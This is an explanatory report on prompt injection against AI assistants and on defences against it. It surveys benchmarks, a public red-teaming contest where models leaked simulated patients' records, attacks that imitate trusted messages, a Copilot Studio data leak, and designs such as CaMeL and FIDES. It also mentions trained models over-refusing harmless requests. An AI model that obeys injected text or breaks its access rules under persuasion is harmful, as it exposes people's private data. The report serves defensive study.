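Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give system messages priority over user messages, and user messages priority over tool results. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, if a developer sets up a car salesman bot, it should speak Spanish when a customer asks, but it should ignore a request to sell a car for a dollar, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

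"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes two kinds of training examples. In the first kind, the instructions fit together. A request with several parts, such as a poem of 20 lines in Spanish, was split across the ranks, and the model was trained to answer as if the whole request had come from the highest rank. In the second kind, the instructions conflicted, and the model was trained to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. Every instruction in a web page was treated as one to ignore. A second model, rewarded whenever it confused the first, wrote the injections for the web page examples.

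The training improved robustness in all the main tests, by up to 63 percent against attempts to extract the system prompt. The researchers had deliberately left some attacks out of the training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than web browsing. Robustness to those rose by up to 34 percent, which suggests the model had learned something more general than a list of known attacks. The training also worked much better than a system prompt that only explained the ranking.

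On most tests the trained model followed harmless instructions almost as well as before. But it became more likely to refuse both innocent questions about its system prompt and harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues also warned that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

Chen and colleagues had already trained models to ignore all instructions in the user's input, and Wallace and colleagues cite that method. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) nevertheless calls the work by Wallace and colleagues the first response to prompt injection based on training. Their approach of training models to rank messages did become common practice. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), providers now train their models to favour higher-ranked messages, which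 makes correct labels a security requirement. If the clinic's software pasted a stranger's registration form into the system message, the training would give the form more influence. Wallace and colleagues therefore advised developers to keep such text out of the system message.

The results for both defences date from 2024. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed defences against prompt injection.

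### AgentDojo's two scores

An injection that makes a model repeat a keyword has hijacked the model without leaking any data. To test whether an assistant would take a harmful action, researchers needed to give it tools and something to steal. *InjecAgent* (2024) is a benchmark of indirect injection against models that use tools. *AgentDojo* (2024), which followed three months later, uses simulated accounts that change as the assistant works.

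AgentDojo covers four settings: office work with email and files, banking, travel booking and team chat. It launched with 97 user tasks, such as summarising unread emails and forwarding the summary to a colleague. Each security test pairs a user task with an injected task, such as sending the user's calendar to an outsider. The injected text appears where a stranger could plausibly have written it, for instance in the body of an email. The first version had 629 of these tests, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations.

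After the assistant finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the email was sent or the money transferred, so AgentDojo doesn't rely on another language model to judge the result. AgentDojo also gives the assistant each injected task directly, as a user request. If the assistant can't complete the task even then, its failure to complete it during an attack is only weak evidence that it resists prompt injection.

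AgentDojo scores usefulness and security separately. The usefulness score is the share of user tasks the assistant completes, which researchers can compare with and without an attack. The security score depends on how often the assistant completes the injected task. An assistant that refused every request would leak nothing but would be useless, which a security score alone would not show.

The original study describes its attacks and defences as "relatively simple", so its early scores are little guide to how assistants would handle a determined attacker. Researchers still use the framework, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models in all four settings. But AgentDojo puts its injected text in content that the assistant reads while working for an honest user. At the clinic, that would cover the registration form but not a patient who logs in and asks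 for Anna's file.

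## Spring 2025: a public contest in which assistants disclosed another patient's records

A public contest in spring 2025 covered both attacks in which the attacker talks to the assistant directly and attacks in which the attacker leaves text for it to read. One of its scenarios closely resembled the clinic.

The security company Gray Swan ran the contest on its website from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times in 44 scenarios, and that over 62,000 of these attacks succeeded.

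The models came from eight developers, and some were not yet public. Participants saw only code names. Each scenario gave the model a role, some rules and usually a set of simulated tools, and participants tried to make it commit a specified violation. There were four kinds of violation: disclosing confidential information, adopting a goal that conflicted with the rules, producing prohibited content and taking a prohibited action. In the direct scenarios, the participant chatted with the assistant. In the indirect scenarios, the conversation already contained an innocent user's request, and the participant wrote part of a tool result, such as the description of a local event.

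### Prizes and judges

The prize fund was $171,800, or less than three dollars per successful attack. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, participants had to write every attack by hand and could score only once for each combination of model and scenario. Half the money went to the people who defeated the most combinations, and each success earned an equal share of another $45,000. Smaller prizes rewarded speed, newcomers and finding harmless requests that the models wrongly refused.

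Code could judge an attack when a tool call was enough to show that it had succeeded. For example, in a scenario about overwriting another user's data, the code compared the user number in the tool call with the logged-in user's. When success depended on what the assistant wrote, three language models read the conversation and decided by majority vote. Participants could appeal a rejection to a stronger model and then to a person at AISI.

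Zou and colleagues later found that some attempts had been wrongly counted as successes, which nobody had a reason to appeal. In a scenario that forbade the assistant to speak French, one participant scored by getting it to repeat a single French word until the answer was long enough. The total of 62,000 successes may therefore be somewhat too high, but Zou and colleagues do not estimate how many were undeserved.

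### The medical clerk

In the scenario most like a clinic, the assistant was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 invented patients. Its system prompt gave the current user's number and six rules. The first four covered how to talk about diagnoses, medicines and medical advice. The last two barred the model from looking up anyone except the current user and from revealing another user's medical records. Participants had to get information from someone else's record.

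The model supplied the lookup tool's only input, a user number. Once a participant's text had led the model to break the fifth rule, the model wrote a tool call with another patient's number, the software ran it, and the model included details from the record in its answer. This took several messages in the example that Zou and colleagues illustrate. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reproduces the conversation, in which the model gives out another patient's height, weight and diagnoses.

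The model had to break both privacy rules before anything leaked, but the rules were adjacent sentences in one prompt, and the same model applied both. An argument that got the model to make the lookup would often get it to report the result as well. The current user's identity was also a number in the prompt, part of the same sequence of tokens as the attacker's messages. After the model wrote the tool call, no other part of the system checked whether this user was entitled to that record, so an attacker only had to persuade the model.

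The contest's judging code checked whether a tool call was for the wrong user. The clerk's software would have prevented the leak if it had made the same check before running the lookup. Permission checks of this kind became a standard recommendation in 2025 and 2026.

Many successful attacks in the contest imitated a more trusted source, such as the system prompt or the model's own reasoning. This pattern is consistent with the later measurements by Ye and colleagues.

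### How often the attacks succeeded

Zou and colleagues give these average attack success rates, where the unit is one session with an assistant:

| Violation | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopting a conflicting goal | 7.0% | not tested | 7.0% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
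| All violations | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

The clerk scenario is in the group of direct attacks on confidential information, which succeeded 7.8 percent of the time, the highest direct rate of the four groups. The group also includes scenarios in which the secret was the assistant's own system prompt, and there is no separate figure for patient records.

Indirect attacks on confidential information succeeded almost four times as often as direct ones. This may be because a direct attacker has to ask for something the rules forbid, whereas an indirect attack arrives in the middle of a legitimate task. But the organisers assigned each scenario to only one type of attack, so the indirect scenarios may have been easier.

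The overall average of 12.7 percent is also much higher than the 3.4 percent given by the raw totals (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). Zou and colleagues do not explain how they averaged the rates. If they gave each scenario equal weight, the easy ones would have raised the average, because participants could finish those quickly and spend most of their attempts on the hard ones.

Gray Swan (2025) published its results in May, using the simpler calculation of dividing each model's successes by its number of chats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the mode where it reasons before answering, had the lowest rate at 1.47 percent, which still amounted to 1,613 successful attacks. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest rate at 6.49 percent. Participants successfully attacked every model in every scenario.

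The top five participants on the leaderboard each succeeded on 924 different combinations of model and scenario. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, there were at most 968 combinations, so each of the five had defeated at least 95 percent of them. All five probably stopped at 924 because they had run out of combinations that counted. A model that resisted more than 98 percent of attempts was therefore little obstacle to a skilled attacker who could keep trying.

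### Reusing 4,700 attacks

Zou and colleagues then tested whether the successful attacks would work again, including on other models. They used a stricter language-model judge to remove doubtful successes and sampled up to five strong attacks for each combination of the 22 models and 44 scenarios. The resulting Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark contains 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840.

They ran the attacks on 19 models and counted the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. With one query per scenario, the share was 20 to 60 percent, depending on the model. With 10 queries it was close to 100 percent for most models, and with 100 queries nearly every model had failed in nearly every scenario. These rates are far higher than those in the contest because every attack in the benchmark had already worked at least once, and one successful attack is enough for a scenario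 to count as a failure.

Attacks often transferred from one model to another. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) said that 15 to 50 percent did. Attacks that defeated the more resistant models also tended to work on the less resistant ones, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. The benchmark attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, neither of which had been in the contest.

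Some attacks needed only small changes to work in many scenarios. One template succeeded in 58 percent of scenarios against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33 percent against Llama 3.3 70B. Someone who wanted a stranger's medical record might therefore be able to adapt an existing attack, and that attack might still work if the clinic switched to another vendor's model.

In the transfer tests, when an attack had taken several messages, the researchers gave the new model the recorded conversation up to the last user message or injected tool result and had it continue from there. This was artificial because the earlier replies came from a different model. If those replies were already cooperative, they may have made the attack more likely to succeed. On the other hand, replaying a recording left no chance to adapt the attack after a refusal, as a person would.

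### Capability and resistance

To test whether more capable models resist attacks without extra work by developers, Zou and colleagues compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with how often transferred attacks succeeded against it. More capable models were slightly harder to attack on average, but the link was weak and had many exceptions. Newer models were hardly more resistant than older ones.

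In Gray Swan's figures, attacks succeeded 2.58 percent of the time against GPT-4.5 and 2.41 percent against GPT-4o, even though GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size and did better on capability tests. Extra reasoning did not consistently help either. It lowered the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 1.61 to 1.47 percent, but the rate for OpenAI's o3-mini was 4.23 percent at its normal setting and 4.75 percent when it was set to reason for longer.

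Comparisons between models are only approximate, because they faced different attempts at different times. OpenAI's o3 was added late, when participants already had well-practised attacks, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have raised the rate at which attacks on it succeeded.

Developers have since replaced the models in the contest, and some newer ones do much better on the benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported in November 2025 that a strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of single attempts. The rate rose to 33.6 percent within 10 attempts and 63 percent within 100, and reached as much as 92 percent for competing models. By April 2026, the rate within 100 attempts was 4.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview but 75.6 percent for a Gemini model, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's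 results. The wide gap between leading developers' models suggests that resistance depends heavily on how a developer trains for it.

The improvement is limited evidence about the medical clerk. The 2026 results cover 19 scenarios, which a companion page, *Gray Swan*, describes as tests of indirect injection. They do not measure how a newer model responds to a logged-in patient who argues for access to someone else's file. No model has proved unbreakable in public, either. In a follow-up contest that the US standards agency NIST helped to analyse, participants defeated all 13 models at least once.

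### From the contest to a real clinic

No real patient's data leaked in the contest, because the tools and records were simulated. Unlike the contest, a real clinic could make attacks harder by limiting the number of messages, noticing hundreds of odd requests from one account, or reporting the account's owner to the police. Participants could fail as often as they liked, and they learned at once whether each attack had worked.

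They were also unusually motivated, because the contest offered prizes and job interviews. This makes it a poor guide to how ordinary customers behave, but not necessarily to how criminals do, since medical records and card numbers can be worth far more than three dollars. Gray Swan sells security services to companies that use AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, although AISI reviewed the final appeals.

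The most important limit is that only the prompt protected the records in the clerk scenario. The results therefore show how well such a prompt withstands determined people, but not how many working assistants rely on a prompt alone.

### Customer-service rules under pressure

Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM Research (2025) tested a similar dependence on written rules in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, using language models as the attackers. They started from τ-bench, an existing benchmark in which one model plays a cooperative customer of an airline or a shop and another plays the assistant. They replaced the customer with CRAFT, an automated attacker that read the company's policy and planned a misleading story around it.

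For the airline, the researchers needed tasks in which the customer wanted something forbidden. To find them, they ran an assistant with no policy, compared its actions with the correct ones, and inspected the differences by hand. They found 20 suitable tasks among the 50, such as cancelling a ticket that the rules did not allow customers to cancel. They counted only actions with consequences, such as bookings and cancellations, and ignored lookups as trivial. At the clinic, a lookup alone can cause the harm, so the airline results measure how well assistants follow rules in general, not how often they disclose records.

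The shop tasks are closer to Anna's case. The researchers added a rule that the assistant must verify a customer's secret code before doing anything sensitive, and made the verification tool report failure every time. Any assistant that changed an order had therefore acted for someone whose identity it had not confirmed.

Nakash and colleagues ran each task four times. If c of n runs succeed, the chance that a random selection of k runs includes at least one success is

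1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With one success in four runs, for example, an attacker who gets two tries has a chance of 1 − 3/6, or 50 percent. The researchers averaged this figure over all the tasks.

CRAFT succeeded in 70.0 percent of single attempts against an airline assistant built on GPT-4o. A simulated customer who simply asked for the forbidden action succeeded in 42.5 percent, and a well-known jailbreak succeeded in 35.0 percent. A company that tested its assistant only with well-known jailbreaks could therefore overestimate its safety.

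CRAFT's success rate rose to 85.0 percent within four tries. If the tries had been independent, it would have reached about 99 percent (1 − 0.3⁴). It fell short because CRAFT succeeded almost every time on some tasks but never on three of the 20, so an average rate can hide both very weak and fairly strong rules.

The identity check in the shop failed less often. CRAFT got past it in 2.5 percent of single tries against GPT-4o and in 31.7 percent against Qwen2.5 70B, an open model. Within four tries, the rates were 6.7 and 46.7 percent. Some of these successes may have come from assistants that never called the verification tool. The tool never approved anyone, so a few lines of code that blocked every order change until the tool had approved the customer would have reduced all these rates to zero.

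The researchers instead tried to strengthen the prompt, and tested three ways of doing so on the airline tasks. These are CRAFT's success rates against GPT-4o:

| Change to the prompt | One try | Within four tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Stating that the policy outranks the user | 57.5% | 80.0% |
| Repeating the whole policy before each reply | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Repeating only the relevant rules before each reply | 36.2% | 55.0% |

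Repeating the relevant rules almost halved the success rate for a single try. But it helped some other models much less. For Qwen2.5 70B, the rate fell only from 80.0 to 71.2 percent. Even with the best of these prompts, GPT-4o broke its rules at least once in 11 of the 20 tasks.

The study is small. CRAFT could read the full policy, which a real customer might not be able to do, but unlike a human attacker, it could not learn from one run to the next.

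### Tenable's travel agent

In December 2025 the security company Tenable demonstrated a leak that needed even less persuasion. Its researchers used Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building assistants without writing code, to make a travel assistant that could create, show and change bookings. They stored the bookings, with invented names and card numbers, in a SharePoint file. According to Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data*, the researchers instructed the assistant to verify a customer's identity before disclosing anything.

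In Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), the researchers tried to limit what a customer could see by choosing a tool that fetches one booking at a time. When they asked for several bookings by number, the assistant called the tool once for each and returned them all in one message, including other customers' card details. The tool limited how many records each call returned, but not whose records they were or how many calls the assistant could make.

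In its headline, Tenable attributes the leak to prompt injection, and its researchers had earlier used injected text to make the assistant list its tools. But the request that exposed the card details was an ordinary question, so a filter that searches for hostile text would have had little to find. The travel agent seems to have treated sharing other people's bookings as part of its job, whereas the medical clerk had to be persuaded to break a rule.

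The same weakness affected booking changes. The assistant needed permission to edit reservations so that customers could change their dates, and this permission also covered the price. The researchers used injected text to cut a trip's price from $1,000 to $0.

Ynetnews describes the problem as a critical vulnerability in Copilot Studio. Tenable's account suggests that the problem lay more in how the assistant was set up, because customers can carry out all of its recommendations. These include finding out which data each tool can reach, moving sensitive data to a separate store, restricting edits to particular fields, and monitoring what the assistant does. If the card numbers had been in a separate store, the travel agent could still have shown a stranger's itinerary, but not the card number.

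Tenable sells security products, and its post ends by promoting one for monitoring AI systems. It also built the assistant it attacked, filled it with made-up data, and reported no success rate. The demonstration shows that someone can easily build a vulnerable assistant by accident, even while trying to restrict it, but it doesn't show how many businesses have done so.

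## From March 2025: system designs that restrict what injected text can do

The medical clerk leaked records because only the prompt protected them. By 2025 a growing number of researchers had stopped looking for a prompt or training method that would make a model trustworthy. They instead assumed that an attacker would sometimes take control of the model, and designed the surrounding software to limit the harm.

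Microsoft advises designers to assume that anything an assistant can do for its user could also happen through a model's mistake or an attacker's injection. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) require that once a model has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action that damages the system or discloses its data. They doubt that general-purpose assistants built on current language models can meet this requirement, so their designs deliberately limit what an assistant can do.

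Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training alone cannot guarantee the separation of instructions from data. Any rule a model learns for telling them apart depends on the text it reads, and the attacker writes some of that text. Some wording must therefore have a nonzero chance of making the model treat data as instructions. The proof is only a sketch, and that chance could be tiny. But the argument explains why designers want software to record the source of each piece of text outside the model, where no wording can change the record.

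### Willison's two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposed an early design of this kind, which splits the work between two models. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary software controller passes material between them.

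Suppose the clinic's receptionist asks for a summary of the latest registration form. The privileged model writes a tool call to fetch the form. The controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as VAR1, and returns only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then writes an instruction to summarize VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and again returns only the name. The privileged model writes an instruction to display VAR2, and the controller puts the summary on the receptionist's screen. Injected text in the form might spoil the summary, but it can't make the assistant open another patient's file.

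Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and, if it is, show it to the privileged model.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. An attacker could also use the text on the screen to persuade the user to copy private data somewhere unsafe.

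### CaMeL, step by step

In March 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which identified another weakness. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the steps without reading the notes, and the quarantined model extracts the name and address from them. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows the plan exactly but sends the document to the attacker.

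The DeepMind system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each piece of data came from. It works in four steps:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted version of the language Python. It sees the request but none of the notes.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address.
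3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so an address extracted from the notes counts as coming from the notes.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. Reading the notes may always be allowed, while sending a document may require a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the software can ask the user.

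In Bob's case, the attacker's address would fail the check in the last step. CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning". Its capabilities are labels on data, while Hardy's were references that gave their holder access to a file.

The design also has a privacy benefit. The privileged model must be strong because it writes programs, but a smaller quarantined model may be good enough to extract an address. The clinic could therefore send the receptionist's request to a privileged model hosted by another company and run the quarantined model on its own computers, so that patients' files never reach the outside host.

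### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s that tracks data through a program and restricts where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines the labels precisely and uses them in FIDES, a system built at Microsoft.

An integrity label records whether an attacker could have influenced the data, and in its simplest form is either "trusted" or "untrusted". A confidentiality label records who may read the data. It can be just "public" or "secret", but a list of permitted readers is more useful.

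When software combines two pieces of data, x and y, into a new piece z, the result gets the stricter label in both respects. It is trusted only if x and y are both trusted, and

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

so only people who may read both can read the result. Anything a model writes gets the combined label of everything in its context window, because the software can't tell which parts influenced the output.

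Suppose Dr Ruiz asks the clinic's assistant to summarise Anna's file together with a letter from an outside laboratory, and to email the summary to Anna. The labels might be:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's file | Trusted | Anna, Dr Ruiz, the nurse |
| Laboratory letter | Untrusted | Anna, Dr Ruiz, the laboratory |
| Summary of both | Untrusted | Anna, Dr Ruiz |

Before sending the email, the software checks that every recipient is allowed to read the summary. Anna is, so she can receive it. The laboratory can't, even though it wrote the letter, because the summary may include parts of Anna's file. The nurse can't receive it either, because the nurse isn't allowed to read the letter. Rewording the summary makes no difference, because the software checks only the summary's label.

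If the letter contained injected text, this check would stop the assistant from sending the summary to a stranger, but the text might still trigger an extra email to Anna. To prevent that, another policy from Costa and colleagues allows a consequential tool call only if trusted data alone led to it. FIDES can satisfy both policies by keeping the letter in a named variable, as in Willison's design, and having a quarantined model write the summary. The decision to email Anna then depends only on Dr Ruiz's request, although the summary remains untrusted.

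FIDES hides a tool result only when reading it would make the label on the planning model's context stricter. The planning model can still read the variable that holds a hidden result, but its context then becomes untrusted and the software blocks many later actions. CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance. The program can branch on what it finds, but the planner can't read a result and change the plan in response.

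Some tasks need only a small fact from untrusted text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer and record this restriction in the answer's label. An attacker who controls the email can then pass at most one bit of information to the planning model, and a policy may allow that risk.

### Six patterns and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare six designs, including the ones behind Willison's proposal and CaMeL:

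| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It can't use one result to choose the next action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data | Injected text can still change what an email says, or other inputs to the planned calls |
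| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can still falsify its own answer |
| Two models | The privileged model handles untrusted text only by name | The quarantined model can return false values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Injected text can still change the content of a message |
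| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's words before the model writes its answer | The user's words still determine the first tool call |

A clinic could use the map-reduce pattern to find all the forms that mention an allergy. A model would read each form separately and answer yes or no, so a malicious form could be wrongly listed but could not affect how the assistant treated the other forms.

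### Tests of CaMeL and FIDES

In a passage that Willison quotes, the DeepMind researchers say that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated accounts. Three later studies by other researchers found that CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but left most ordinary tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026) used the full benchmark, *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) used its 16 banking tasks, and *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open models, most of them small. Each study proposes a competing design, so none is a neutral test.

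| Test | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29.9% | 60.8% with the study's own system |
| CaMeL, Garby and colleagues | 0 of 588 | 37.5% | 67% and 71% for CaMeL without policy checks |
| CaMeL, Xu and colleagues | 20 of 13,935 | 24.9% | 59.4% with no defence |
| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | 0 | 50.0% | 84.3% with no defence |

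The FIDES row averages AgentDojo's four settings equally. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic assistant with the same policy checks, but its completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than that of an assistant with no defence. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks on FIDES. Costa and colleagues inspected them by hand and rejected all three, because the scoring sometimes counts an attack as successful when the action was blocked or the policy allows it.

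Zero successes in 629 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.5 percent (the upper 95 percent confidence bound). The design of these systems is a stronger reason to trust them, because ordinary code makes the final decision about each tool call, and that code does not follow instructions in injected text.

Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL with its policy checks switched off. Only 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded, so planning before reading untrusted text provided most of the protection. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in the program for the user's task. For example, a request for a summary of recent payments produces a program that can't send money. The policy checks stopped the remaining attacks but roughly halved the number of tasks completed. On this benchmark, that loss seems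 to outweigh the added protection. The checks might be more worthwhile against attackers who study the system and choose attacks that fit its plans, which AgentDojo's standard attacks don't do.

The estimates of usefulness are less certain than those of security. CaMeL was tested on only 16 banking tasks, so the 95 percent confidence interval around its 37.5 percent result is about 11 to 64 percent. Some of the attack runs also never finished. Xu and colleagues' figure is low partly because they used small models, which often couldn't write a working program. With one model, this happened in 68 percent of runs.

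CaMeL also costs more to run because it uses more tokens. With GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Xu and colleagues measured 93,700 tokens per task, against 28,000 with no defence. The increase can be much larger for an assistant that operates a computer through its screen. On 17 such tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) recorded a rise from about 13,000 output tokens to 456,000, but the whole CaMeL run cost $5.40, not counting a model that the researchers ran on their own machines. Costa and colleagues give no comparable count for FIDES, but they say that they have not optimised it and that its calls to the quarantined model add time and tokens.

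### A reply about usefulness

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), a team that includes several of FIDES's designers, object in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison holds defended and undefended assistants to different standards. The defended assistant has to finish each task without human approval, while the scoring treats the undefended one as if a person had approved everything it did. In practice, many assistants ask a person to approve consequential actions, but they don't need to ask when a policy check can show that an action is safe.

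They therefore counted the tasks that an assistant could finish without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an assistant that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3 percent, while FIDES finished 50.1 percent. Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1 percent by telling the planning model about the labels and policies so that it could avoid blocked actions. By this measure, information-flow control makes an assistant more useful.

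This reply is fair for businesses that would otherwise require approvals, but not for those that would let the assistant act freely. Kolluri and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels replace approvals only as a defence against attacks. An assistant can still misunderstand an honest request and book the wrong appointment.

### When the attacker is the user

Most of these designs would do little against the malicious patient who logs in and asks for Anna's file. Willison's design treats the user's words as trusted, and FIDES does the same by default. Kolluri and colleagues say that direct prompt injection is outside the scope of FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia. In CaMeL, for example, the privileged model could write a program to fetch and display Anna's file, and the program would do so.

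Kolluri and colleagues allow a message to be sent if its recipients are permitted readers or if the decision to send it was based only on trusted data. The second condition lets an honest user share a document with someone who isn't yet a permitted reader, but it also lets a malicious user choose the recipient. Costa and colleagues describe a stricter policy that requires both conditions.

Confidentiality labels could still protect Anna if the clinic set them up for this threat. The label on her file would list its permitted readers, and the software would treat the chat window as a channel that only the logged-in patient can read. FIDES normally checks tool calls but not replies to the user, though Costa and colleagues note that developers can add a check on replies. The software would then block any answer based on Anna's file, including a summary or paraphrase, before it reached another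 patient. Checking permissions before the lookup would be simpler and would keep Anna's file out of the context window.

Two of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' patterns do address malicious users. An action selector limits users to the listed actions, provided the software also removes their words before the assistant replies. The paper's example of context minimisation is a customer who tries to talk a sales assistant into a large discount. The software turns the customer's message into a database query, deletes the message, and then lets the model write an answer. At the clinic, that would stop a patient's arguments from affecting the wording of the reply. But the query might fetch the wrong person's file, so the clinic would still need to take the patient number from the login.

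*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system for an assistant that holds one person's private records. It defends against outsiders who talk to the assistant and try to get those records through misleading requests. FlowSeal's software intercepts every tool call that would write or share data. It tracks which protected records the assistant has read and looks up whether the recipient is allowed to have them. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares the records with the proposed message and decides whether to block it.

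With FlowSeal, 0 to 3.3 percent of the sensitive items leaked, depending on the test. When a defence only instructed the model to verify identity and consent, 43.8 to 75.6 percent leaked under the researchers' three new attacks. FlowSeal completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9 percent.

The separate model can make mistakes, so FlowSeal doesn't offer an absolute guarantee. The study also excludes prompt injection, which Shim and colleagues take to mean open attempts to override the assistant's instructions. But a misleading request that makes a model break its privacy rules can do the same damage. They did not test FIDES. They say it leaves enforcement to the model, but in Costa and colleagues' design, ordinary code enforces the policies.

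### Who writes the labels and policies

Someone has to decide which data is trusted, who may read it and what each tool may do. In a passage Willison quotes, the DeepMind researchers acknowledge that CaMeL requires users to write and maintain security policies. They also warn that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, finds such policies hard to think through and is nervous about any system that leaves them to ordinary users.

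The labels can be wrong even if the code enforces them correctly. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared the email more widely. For integrity, they labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gives a clear test, but a real clinic doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. If its staff copied a stranger's registration form into the patient database and the software labelled the whole database as trusted, any injected text in the form would be labelled trusted too.

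Developers also have to document their tools more fully. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of assistants, explains that the planning model must write code to read a tool's result before seeing one, so the tool's description must specify the result's format. The descriptions in AgentDojo did not. The paper describes adding this information as a modest task that developers do only once for each set of tools.

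Having the model write the rules saves work but weakens the protection. Xu and colleagues tested 15 models in three systems where the assistant's own model writes a policy, plan or checklist that code then enforces. Attacks succeeded against 11 to 14 of the models, depending on the system.

In their own system, CapLite, ordinary code derives the rules from the tools' descriptions. Before reading any tool results, the assistant must commit to every action that changes or sends something. Each recipient, amount or record number in those actions must also appear exactly in the user's request. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than an undefended assistant. But it completed only 28.1 percent of ordinary tasks. If Dr Ruiz asked it to email "the laboratory" without giving an address, it would have to ask for one. CapLite also treats the request as trusted,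 so a malicious patient could pass the check on record numbers by typing Anna's patient number.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

Some requests require the assistant to follow instructions in an outsider's text, such as paying an invoice or changing an address to match a form. Costa and colleagues found that about 43 percent of AgentDojo's banking and team chat tasks depended on data the assistant had to read first, compared with 5 percent of its office tasks. Many of FIDES's failures in banking were intentional, because the policy blocked the assistant from making payments once it had read a file of instructions.

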